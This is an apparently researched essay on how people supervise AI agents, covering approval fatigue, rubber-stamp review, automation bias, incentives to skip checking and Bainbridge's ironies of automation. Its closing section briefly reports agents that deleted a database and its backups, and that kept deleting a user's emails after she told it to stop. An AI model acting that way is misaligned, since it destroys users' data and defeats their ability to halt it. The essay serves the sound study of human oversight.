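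The researchers call these results preliminary. Mostly different people rated the two versions, nobody was randomly assigned to either, and the study reports ratings of speed but no measured times for PlowPilot. Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from good predictions. PlowPilot's users were happier partly because they no longer had to watch constantly. An agent that asked equally often but at random moments might have pleased them nearly as much. Comparing PlowPilot with such an agent would show what the predictions add.

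### How people supervise agents in practice

Outside experiments, users mostly choose how often to check, and they tend to check less as they gain experience. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with AI agents, including its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving any individual actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after about 750 sessions.

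Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. The two trends are consistent, since someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt. Experienced users seem to interrupt when needed instead of approving each action. That saves time only if they pay enough attention to notice when something goes wrong.

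Experience may be only part of the explanation. According to Anthropic's report, as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time. Some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in the last months of 2025, which could reflect better models, more trust or both.

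People also oversee complex work less. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports human oversight for about 87% of simple tasks but only 67% of complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that complex tasks involve too many actions for anyone to approve each one. The agent partly makes up for this by asking roughly twice as many questions on the most complex tasks as on simple ones. It also stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it.

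### Approving without reading

A checkpoint is useful only if the person looks at the work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented. Most of the requested actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. A plan comes up once and concerns the goal of the work, whereas permission requests may come up forty times a day, each for a single command.

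Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

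Fatigue would explain the decline, though testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The 17% is more worrying, because even fresh testers let through five out of six dangerous commands. They had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, and developers might take more care with their own files. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

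Many users had already turned off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules to let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off entirely.

Reviewers of finished code may grow less careful in a similar way. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, in which approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points over time while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. But the code may have improved, which would justify more approvals.

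In the worked example, checking more often can let more errors through if the analyst pays less attention to each check. Suppose each of the ten steps is right 95% of the time. If she checks once, at the end, and catches 80% of faulty reports, about 12% of the reports she accepts still contain an error. If she instead checks every step with less attention, so that each check catches only half of the errors and no later check catches the rest, 23% of her accepted reports contain an error and the job takes 51 minutes instead of 34.

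Even a careful reader may add little if the agent has already recommended an answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis that involved choices with more than one reasonable answer. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent favoured, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the recommendation was random, agreement that high means the agent largely determined choices the analysts were supposed to be making, though following it wasn't necessarily a mistake. If the sales agent asks "Keep both sets of orders?" and recommends yes, the analyst's approval may be very weak evidence that the orders aren't duplicates.

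## Finding the agent's errors, and what review costs

The expected-time formula represents review as a single number, v, and assumes that the analyst finds every error. In practice, reviewing a workbook takes several steps, and she can miss errors in any of them.

She has to work out which files the agent read, how it combined them and what the formulas refer to, all of which she already knows when she builds the report herself. Then she tests the result, for instance by checking that the company total equals the sum of the regional totals. If a test fails, she has to find the fault, which may lie several steps before the cell that looks wrong. She also has to decide whether to keep the workbook, repair it or throw it away. She has to understand and test the workbook every month, so that time belongs in v. She searches for a fault only after a test has failed, so the search is part of the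 repair, f H.

A workbook can pass a sensible test and still be wrong. With the duplicate orders left in, every regional total still matches its file, and the company total still matches the sum of the regional totals. Counting distinct order numbers would expose the problem, but she will think to do that only if she knows that the agent stacked the three files without comparing them.

Reviewers may also need to check an agent's work more than once to decide what to keep. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study in which developers easily accepted AI suggestions at first but eventually kept only 52% of them.

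Better displays can make some of this faster. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how the display of an agent's actions affects people's ability to check them. The paper's new interface spelled out the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their verdicts, but the verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. The interface seems to have lowered v without much changing the number of missed errors.

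### What a missed error costs

Let m be the share of faulty reports that she accepts because she misses the error, and L the loss from each, in minutes of work. The expected time becomes

T = s + v + (1 − p) [(1 − m) f H + m L]

Here p must be the chance that the report is right, because she now also accepts some that are wrong. Suppose she misses a quarter of the faulty reports, and each one she misses leads to 200 minutes of corrections, phone calls and apologies. Agent A is the accurate one whose failures take a long time to fix, and agent B fails twice as often but leaves live formulas.

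| Agent | Accuracy (p) | Repair cost (f) | Time if she finds every error | Time if she misses a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.5 | 30 minutes | 35.5 minutes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 19.2 minutes | 37.4 minutes |

The more accurate agent is now the better choice, because ease of repair helps only with errors that are found. Missed errors add an average of 20 minutes per report for B and 10 minutes for A.

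A is only slightly better. B is still the better choice if a missed error leads to less than 162 minutes of lost time, or if she misses fewer than about 21% of the faulty reports. The two agents would be equal if B's visible formulas helped her miss only 22% of its errors while she still missed 25% of A's. So before choosing the more accurate agent, she should check whether she reviews both equally well.

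The formula leaves out false alarms, where she rejects a report that was fine. It also treats L as her own loss, although much of it may fall on a client or her employer.

### How long to keep checking

In the comparison, she spends the same amount of time reviewing each workbook, even though B's are twice as likely to be wrong. If instructing the agent takes 3 of the 12 minutes, each review takes 9.

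*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models checking as a search with diminishing returns. Early minutes find a lot, later ones find less, and at some point another minute of checking saves less than a minute of trouble. If q is the chance that a report is faulty before she looks, the best time to spend works out to

t = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (L − f H)

κ measures how slowly she finds errors. If 9 minutes find three quarters of them, every 4.5 minutes halves the chance that an error is still hidden, and κ is about 6.5. Below an error rate of q†, checking doesn't pay at all.

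| Agent | Error rate | Best review time | Reports sent out wrong | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 8 minutes | 5.9% | 35.4 minutes |
| B | 40% | 16 minutes | 3.6% | 32.4 minutes |
| B, improved | 10% | 7 minutes | 3.6% | 18 minutes |
| B, improved further | 3% | none | 3% | 9 minutes |

With the right amount of review for each, B is ahead again by three minutes. Its errors are quick to fix once she has found them, so finding them is worth more of her time.

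The second and third rows both show 3.6%, which is the more surprising result. When the accuracy of B's agent rises from 60% to 90%, her clients see no fewer faulty reports, because she checks less when the agent is better. *Counting the Bandages* finds that, in this model, a better AI reduces the errors that get through only once its error rate falls below q†, where people have stopped checking. Making checking easier lowers q† and so reduces the errors that get through while people are still checking.

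For work with very high stakes, the model also implies that raising accuracy from 90% to 99% saves as much checking time as raising it from 99% to 99.9%. At the analyst's speed, each improvement would save about 15 minutes.

All this assumes that she always finds more errors by spending more time. But she won't find the duplicates by running tests that they pass, and she can't tell figures an agent has made up from real ones without opening the source. She also has to know q, and an agent's error rate on last year's reports may not hold for this year's.

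### When it makes sense for a worker not to check

The discussion so far has assumed that the person who checks the agent's work bears the loss from any errors she misses, but employees usually don't bear all of it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a self-interested worker and an employer who bears the consequences of her work.

The worker chooses two things: d, the probability that she gives the task to the AI, and e, the effort she puts into checking its answer. If she catches an error, she redoes the task from scratch. Her chance of ending up with a correct result is

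P = (1 − d) pₕ + d [pₐ + (1 − pₐ) φ(e) pₕ]

where pₕ is her own accuracy, pₐ is the AI's, and φ(e) is the chance that she catches an AI error with effort e. She gains something if the result is right, loses something if it is wrong, and subtracts the cost of her effort. Her net gain rises or falls in a straight line with d, so the best d is always 0 or 1. That leaves her with three ways to work: by hand, with the AI and some checking, or with the AI and no checking.

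In the main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. She gains 8 units from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one, a difference of 14. For the employer, the difference is 26. The employer bears only 30% of the burden of her effort.

Suppose a worker saves 2.5 units of effort by handing a task to the AI and not checking the result. Her chance of success drops by ten percentage points, a loss of 1.4 to her, so she comes out 1.1 ahead. Her employer loses 2.6 from the lower success rate and gains 0.75 from her lighter workload, a net loss of 1.85. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, since she isn't lazy or mistaken about the AI. Checking would be worthwhile if she were good at it, but below a skill of about 0.18 on the model's scale from 0 to 1, even the first bit of checking takes more effort than it is worth to her.

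Small differences in skill can change behaviour sharply because the choice of d is all-or-nothing. Suppose two quick workers can each do the task by hand with only 1 unit of effort. One has a checking skill of 0.35 and does everything herself. The other has a skill of 0.36, hands everything over and checks at about three quarters of full effort. She catches about 35% of the AI's errors and gets 74.3% of tasks right, slightly fewer than her colleague's 75%. Around that level of skill, the two ways of working are almost equally good for the worker, so a tiny difference in skill can switch her from one to the other. The employer can therefore be slightly worse off with the better checker.

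A better AI can have the same effect on a larger scale. Workers who are poor at checking leave the task to the AI and don't check its output if doing the task by hand would cost them more than 1.4 units. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, that limit falls to 0.7. A worker with a cost of 1 therefore stops doing the task by hand, where she was right 75% of the time, and starts sending on unchecked AI work that is right 70% of the time.

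Delegation changes less abruptly in real offices than in the model. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the amount delegated, some workers delegate part of the time and the change becomes gradual, but over-delegation remains. The model also holds checking skill fixed, though people who stop doing a task may lose some of their ability to check it.

In one variation, workers could fix a caught error for 80% of the cost of doing the task by hand, and the results hardly changed. In the example, the worker with a skill of 0.36 catches an error in about 12% of tasks, so the 20% discount saves her an average of 0.025 units per task, when 14 units depend on the outcome. Workers who don't check never use the discount. This supports the point about missed errors, but it doesn't show that repair cost is unimportant in general. Agent B's discount is larger, at 70%, and redoing work in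 the example costs little compared with getting it wrong.

The researchers also show how to fit the model to data, using a clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI. With the AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time per case and spent nearly all of the remaining time checking. According to the fitted model, this checking caught only 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate is very fragile because it rests on a difference of one case. The AI alone got 14 of the 38 cases fully right, and the clinician with the AI got 15. Huang and colleagues offer the estimate as an illustration, not as a test of the model.

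In the model, employers can get more workers to check the agent's work by paying them to do so, where somebody can observe the checking. A tight time limit has the opposite effect, because some people who would have done the task by hand no longer have time to, and give it to the agent without checking the result.

### Automation bias

Workers in that model check too little because checking isn't worth it to them. People may also check too little because they trust the machine too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) separates errors of commission, in which a person accepts something wrong that the AI produced, from errors of omission, in which she overlooks a problem because the AI didn't flag it. An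 analyst makes an error of commission if she approves the agent's mistaken merger of two customers, and one of omission if she doesn't look for duplicates because the agent's summary lists no data problems.

The best-known experiment on AI quality and human effort predates agents. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because he built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had measured this ability. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect algorithm, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no algorithm, and told those with an algorithm how accurate it was. Recruiters practised on the first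 12 applications with feedback, and the main results cover the other 32.

Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent more time on each application, opened more of its sections and followed the advice less often than those with the 85% algorithm. They also judged the applicants more accurately, as measured on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of that advantage. Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get better results from a worse algorithm if it keeps people attentive.

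The evidence on effort is stronger than the evidence on accuracy. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in how often they were right about whether to interview an applicant. The economist Jason Collins calculates from the paper's regression results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without an algorithm, 75.4% with the weaker one and 74.4% with the stronger one (Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*). Anyone who always followed the stronger algorithm would have been right about 85% of the time. So the recruiters who had it overruled it too often, or on the wrong applicants, and took less care in doing so.

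Collins also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters read that the better algorithm had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Either the percentage or the wording could have changed their behaviour. He expects the results on time and effort to replicate, but not the result on accuracy. That seems fair, and the result on effort is the important one for the analyst. It agrees with the search model, in which people check a better agent less.

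A newer and much larger experiment suggests a reason to keep work easy to change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. The missed-error formula treats f and m as independent. If people leave errors in because fixing them takes effort, then lowering f also lowers m, and agent B's live formulas are worth more than the missed-error formula implies. The task was simple labelling, though, and the effect may be smaller when the reviewer's name is on the report.

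Interviews help explain how people come to do this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described skimming summaries, approving commands without examining them and building on code they hadn't read. They did this when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the agent had been right many times before. Sometimes this was a deliberate and sensible way to save effort. One participant became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". If people need to see a failure before they become careful again, they will seldom do so with an agent that rarely fails visibly. The interviews can't show how common this behaviour is or how many errors it let through.

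Explanations don't reliably help people catch an AI's errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes made people rely on an AI more than they should. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with working it out alone. Asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation also reduced it. The analyst could write down a rough estimate of this month's total before she opens the workbook. That would take a minute and might reveal that a large batch of orders was counted twice.

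People can also be too distrustful of AI work. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* reports experiments in which evaluators rated the same text lower when it was labeled AI-generated, even if the label was false. A reviewer with that prejudice would raise false alarms and spend time fixing work that was fine.

### When output grows faster than review

While a single analyst can decide how long to check one workbook, an organisation has to divide a limited amount of checking among everything its agents produce. Software companies were the first to have to do this.

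In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared their later activity. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to the main code, and a release is a version packaged for users.

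| Measure of output | After adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products. They fit a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. With that elasticity, if code and human effort counted equally at a stage, even unlimited code would raise the stage's output by only 26% unless people also did more work.

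The data are consistent with review holding back software output, but they can't separate its effect from other causes. The researchers infer the human bottleneck from the pattern in the table and don't measure review time. Much of the drop comes before a reviewer is involved, between lines of code and commits, and may mean that AI writes long code. Between a pull request and a release, people also test, plan and decide what is worth shipping. A release can also contain any number of pull requests, so developers may be putting more into each release.

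Weak demand may also be a constraint, in which case faster review wouldn't help much. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines review directly, using a mid-sized software company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. By the paper's more cautious estimate, AI use accounts for a roughly 1.5-fold increase, and changes that affected the whole company account for the rest.

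The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Each person seems to have done a nearly fixed amount of careful review, and the extra code got a silent approval, a machine review, or both.

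This is good evidence that human review didn't keep up, but it doesn't show that review kept output down. Output doubled, and the share of pull requests that got merged fell only from 91% to 85%. Late in the period, the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so human review fell behind partly by policy. The review figures also describe one company over time, with no comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened without AI.

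It is unclear whether more errors got through. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the records don't show whether the bugs were old or new. He and colleagues read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that their measures miss many defects and any slow decline in how easy the code is to maintain. In the formula's terms, the company cut v for each change, but the effect on m and L is unknown.

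AI-written code also took reviewers longer once they engaged with it. Its pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have needed more time to understand the code, though code labeled as AI-written could also have been for harder tasks.

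Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though the cause is uncertain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so it seems to come from a few very active people rather than a general habit of accepting AI code without review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI were closed without any explicit review. Those from developers with little stake in the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, although a cautious project would review them more closely.

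An organisation that can't review everything properly can review all of it briefly or some of it well. Suppose the analyst's firm has 6 hours a month for review, enough for 9 minutes on each of forty reports, and agents then triple the number of reports to 120. The search model predicts that she will catch 37% of the errors if she spends 3 minutes on each report, but only 25% if she reviews forty at random for 9 minutes each. If she can choose forty that contain half of all the errors, she again catches about 37%. These figures assume that she starts finding errors at once. If she needs the first 3 minutes to understand how the agent built the workbook, the short reviews catch nothing, and she does better to review forty for 9 minutes each.

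## Staying ready to take over

Once the agent builds the sales report every month, the analyst works on the data herself only when something has gone wrong. She then has to fix a workbook she didn't build, using skills she no longer practises. The expected-time formula uses a fixed repair time, but her repairs could take longer the more time she spends relying on the agent.

### Bainbridge's argument

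*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, draws on process plants and aircraft. It describes a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to include the hardest cases, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

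Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to keep correcting. The out-of-practice operator also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge of how the process behaves, which people recall less easily when they seldom use it.

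The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge describes this knowledge as predictions and decisions that take time to build up, not just a memory of the latest readings. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine hasn't had that preparation. And because a takeover usually means something is wrong, the operator needs more skill and less other work than usual.

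A company installs a machine because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to monitor it. If the machine weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The first people to supervise an automated plant still have the skills to run it by hand because they used to do so, but their successors won't. Similarly, the analyst has built her report for years, but her replacement may never have built one. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

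### Attention, awareness and skill

The evidence for these separate effects differs in strength. On attention, Bainbridge relies on laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a driving-simulator study in which drivers who had to take over braked later if the automation had previously always worked than if it had worked half the time.

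Findings from partly automated cars are less consistent. According to Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. Some also found that the automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

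Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. De Winter and colleagues note that drivers who have a reason to stay attentive can be more aware with automation than without it, probably because they have fewer manual tasks to think about. But a review of driving experiments found that awareness got worse when drivers did something else while the automation was driving. That is a problem for the analyst, because she saves the most time by doing other work while the agent runs.

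The best experimental evidence on skill decay is old and fairly reassuring. In a 1958 study, 300 people spent one or eight hours learning to keep a model plane level and pointed straight ahead despite disturbances, then returned after anywhere from a day to two years. Those who returned after one or two years did worse at first but caught up in about 15 minutes. But other research suggests that people forget step-by-step procedures more readily than this kind of continuous control, and cleaning a spreadsheet is closer to a procedure.

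It is harder to show that automation causes people to lose skills at work. De Winter and colleagues describe the evidence up to 2022 as scarce and correlational. In one simulator study, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, but the two groups flew different types of aircraft. A convincing study would have to follow people with and without automation for a long time, and few pilots or employers would agree to that. It would also have to distinguish forgetting a skill from never having learned it well. Even without such a study, the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines in 2017 to allow and encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit.

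### More automation and harder takeovers

A 2014 meta-analysis tested whether more automation makes failures harder to handle. It combined 18 experiments, mostly with students, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the machine did more of a given stage of the work or also handled later stages. The stages ranged from acquiring information to acting on it.

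For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
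| Second task, while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while the automation worked but worsened performance after it failed. The result for situation awareness was barely statistically significant, and the result for workload was not significant. The researchers found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

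These values don't measure the size of the effects. The researchers ranked two conditions as tied if they didn't differ significantly, and if they did, a small difference counted the same as a large one. The analyst therefore can't infer from a tau of −0.34 whether taking over would add two minutes or an hour to her work.

The trade-off looked sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across the six experiments that compared degrees of automation on either side of that boundary, tau averaged +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. But judging by the results for individual experiments, the −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six. The boundary is still a plausible place to keep a person involved. For example, an agent could list the order numbers found in two regional files and leave the analyst to decide whether to delete one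 copy or keep both.

A later experiment compared automation that recommended an action with automation that carried it out, in a simulated submarine-tracking task. Both lowered participants' workload, but recommendations made them worse at the tasks they still did entirely by hand. Automatic action didn't, and it didn't reduce their situation awareness compared with having no automation. When the automation failed, participants with automatic action were less likely to notice than those with recommendations. Immediately afterwards, they also classified what they were tracking less accurately than people who had worked without automation, but their later manual work showed no loss.

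For the analyst, noticing is the hard part, so the submarine result is a warning even though people recovered quickly. A study of simulated air traffic control had a similar result. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people stepped in when automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Those with the lower degree of automation resolved it faster.

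Some human-factors researchers doubt that such experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. That seems a fair objection to using the averages as a design rule, but it doesn't explain away the repeated finding that people handle failures worse after relying on more automation.

### The cliff-edge principle

One response is to avoid partial automation. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, argue that a person should keep control of a task until a machine can do all of it with perfect reliability. They call this the cliff-edge principle, because the level of automation would jump from low to full.

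Their argument is about automation that is almost reliable enough. People learn to depend on it and are then unprepared when it fails. The automation also handles the easy cases, where people need little help, and leaves them the hard ones. Improving it doesn't solve this until it no longer needs a person, because people become less prepared for failures as failures become rarer.

Young and Stanton make an exception for small tasks that need little conscious thought or exceed human limits. A car's traction control, for example, can work by itself without confusing the driver about who is driving. For everything else, they would use the technology to inform people in the meantime. The sensors behind adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, could instead warn drivers when they are too close.

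While people wait, they give up the benefits of automation. Young and Stanton acknowledge models in which self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that the predictions may ignore problems between drivers and automation, and that better information could make human drivers safer too. But they don't estimate how many lives better information would save, so we can't tell from their reply whether waiting is worth it.

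For the sales report, this principle would mean that the agent flags possible duplicates while the analyst builds the workbook. She would lose most of the 41 minutes a month that she saves with agent B, which gets 60% of reports right and leaves live formulas. That is a lot of time to lose to avoid a problem she may be able to handle by reading the workbook carefully. Young and Stanton are mainly concerned with safety-critical systems, in which people may have to take over at short notice.

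A related argument about decision tools for courts, police and border control is that a tool need not be perfect, but in high-stakes work it should generally replace a person's judgment only if it is significantly better than a human expert at that decision, or at that part of it. The danger is that a tool works well enough for people to stop checking it while it still needs checking.

If a tool doesn't meet the condition, an organisation can wait until it does, or split the decision, giving the machine only the parts it is clearly better at so that the person can concentrate on the rest. The analyst might let the agent add up the totals without checking its arithmetic, but decide for herself which orders are duplicates. By the same argument, an organisation could also, with caution, use a tool so obviously imperfect that nobody is tempted to trust it blindly. The recruiters who paid more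 attention when they had a weaker algorithm lend this some support.

However, the condition combines two different standards, since a system can be better than people without being close to perfect. One of the argument's own examples is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75% of the time, compared with 60% for legal experts. People who accept its predictions without checking them will still be wrong a quarter of the time. Being better than humans is a good reason to prefer the software to an unaided expert, but it doesn't show that checking the software is pointless.

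### Sharing control instead of trading it

Another response is to keep the person active throughout. De Winter and colleagues distinguish traded control, in which a person and a machine do the same task at different times, from shared control, in which they do it at the same time. A driver who switches on automated steering and later takes the wheel back is trading control. In haptic shared control, a motor gently pushes the steering wheel towards the computer's target course, and the driver can follow or resist the push without switching it off.

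The paper is a debate, and only Abbink defends shared control as the general solution. He argues that drivers who constantly feel what the automation is doing will learn its limits, keep their skills and be ready when it fails. In one simulator study he cites, the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had handed it over drove off the road.

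De Winter replies that such failures are rare, and that shared control keeps human error in the system for little benefit. In one experiment, drivers averaged 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with haptic guidance and 8.7 cm without it. But they drove about 8 km/h faster with guidance, which could cancel out some of the gain in safety. And if the driver tries to change lanes while the computer is steering to stay in the lane, the two push the wheel in opposite directions.

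His strongest evidence comes from simulated emergencies in which the car had to steer around a pedestrian. If the automation works correctly in 99% of emergencies and steers into oncoming traffic in the other 1%, he calculates that 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions with the automation alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. The experiment was bound to favour automation when it worked, because the researchers had programmed it to avoid the pedestrian every time. Still, it shows that a person can make things worse by staying involved when there is no time to think.

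Petermeijer's answer depends on the complexity of the surroundings and the time available. He prefers traded control on simple roads, where the car can give plenty of warning, and shared control where the automation may reach its limits suddenly. He also points out that there is little evidence for Abbink's claim that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally engaged, and a driver can hold the steering wheel while thinking about something else.

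Young and Stanton cite this debate to support limiting automation, but it only partly does. Abbink agrees that leaving a person to supervise is dangerous, but he would combine automation with human control, which Young and Stanton's principle discourages. De Winter wants more automation, even before it is perfect.

Most AI agents work by traded control, in which the person and the agent take turns. The analyst, for example, pauses the agent, corrects a step and presses "resume". Autocomplete in a code editor isn't shared control under the paper's definition either, because it suggests an action and leaves the person to decide. The design agent CLEO came closer to shared control, since designers sometimes worked on the canvas at the same time as the agent. An earlier version had reversed some of their edits, much as a steering wheel can push against a driver. Traded control suits the sales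 report well by Petermeijer's time criterion, because nothing bad happens while the analyst reads the workbook before taking over.

### What carries over to office work

The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's observations to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person monitors them. Two facts she noted make the office case easier: a system can just shut down when it fails if stopping the process is simple and cheap, and people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

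Losing track of the work therefore mostly slows the analyst down. Suppose she needs 15 minutes before each repair to work out what state the report is in, the shorter of the two times in Bainbridge's account of operators getting ready for a shift. Agent B fails on 40% of reports, so this adds an average of 6 minutes per report and raises her expected time from 19.2 to 25.2 minutes, which is still less than half the time she takes to build a report by hand.

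Skill loss can make an agent seem more valuable even as the work takes longer. Suppose that after a few years without practice, she needs 90 minutes instead of 60 to build the report by hand, and her repairs also take 50% longer. Her expected time with agent B rises from 19.2 to 22.8 minutes, but the agent appears to save her 67 minutes per report instead of 41 because her time by hand has risen by more. A firm that wants to know what it has gained should compare her time with the agent to the 60 minutes she needed before she started using it.

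Actions that nobody can undo are closer to the emergencies in driving and process control. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge advises relying on an automatic response, and not building the process at all if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The coding agent that deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds is an example. Denying the agent permission to delete anything would have helped, but a better-prepared user would hardly have made a difference. Readiness matters more when there are a few minutes to act, as when an agent kept deleting a user's emails while she told it from her phone to stop.

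Failures can be harder to notice in office work than in driving. A driver knows that something is wrong when the car leaves its lane, but a workbook with duplicate orders looks normal. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control, and says that automatic systems should fail obviously. An agent that can't read a bill should leave the cell empty, because if it fills in a plausible number, the analyst won't know that she needs to take over.

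For now, many agents fail often enough to keep their users in practice. If agent B gets 40% of reports wrong, she repairs about five a year, although she practises only the steps that went wrong. If it improves until it gets only 3% wrong, she will repair one roughly every three years. She will then be much closer to Bainbridge's operator, who seldom has to step in and may have forgotten how.

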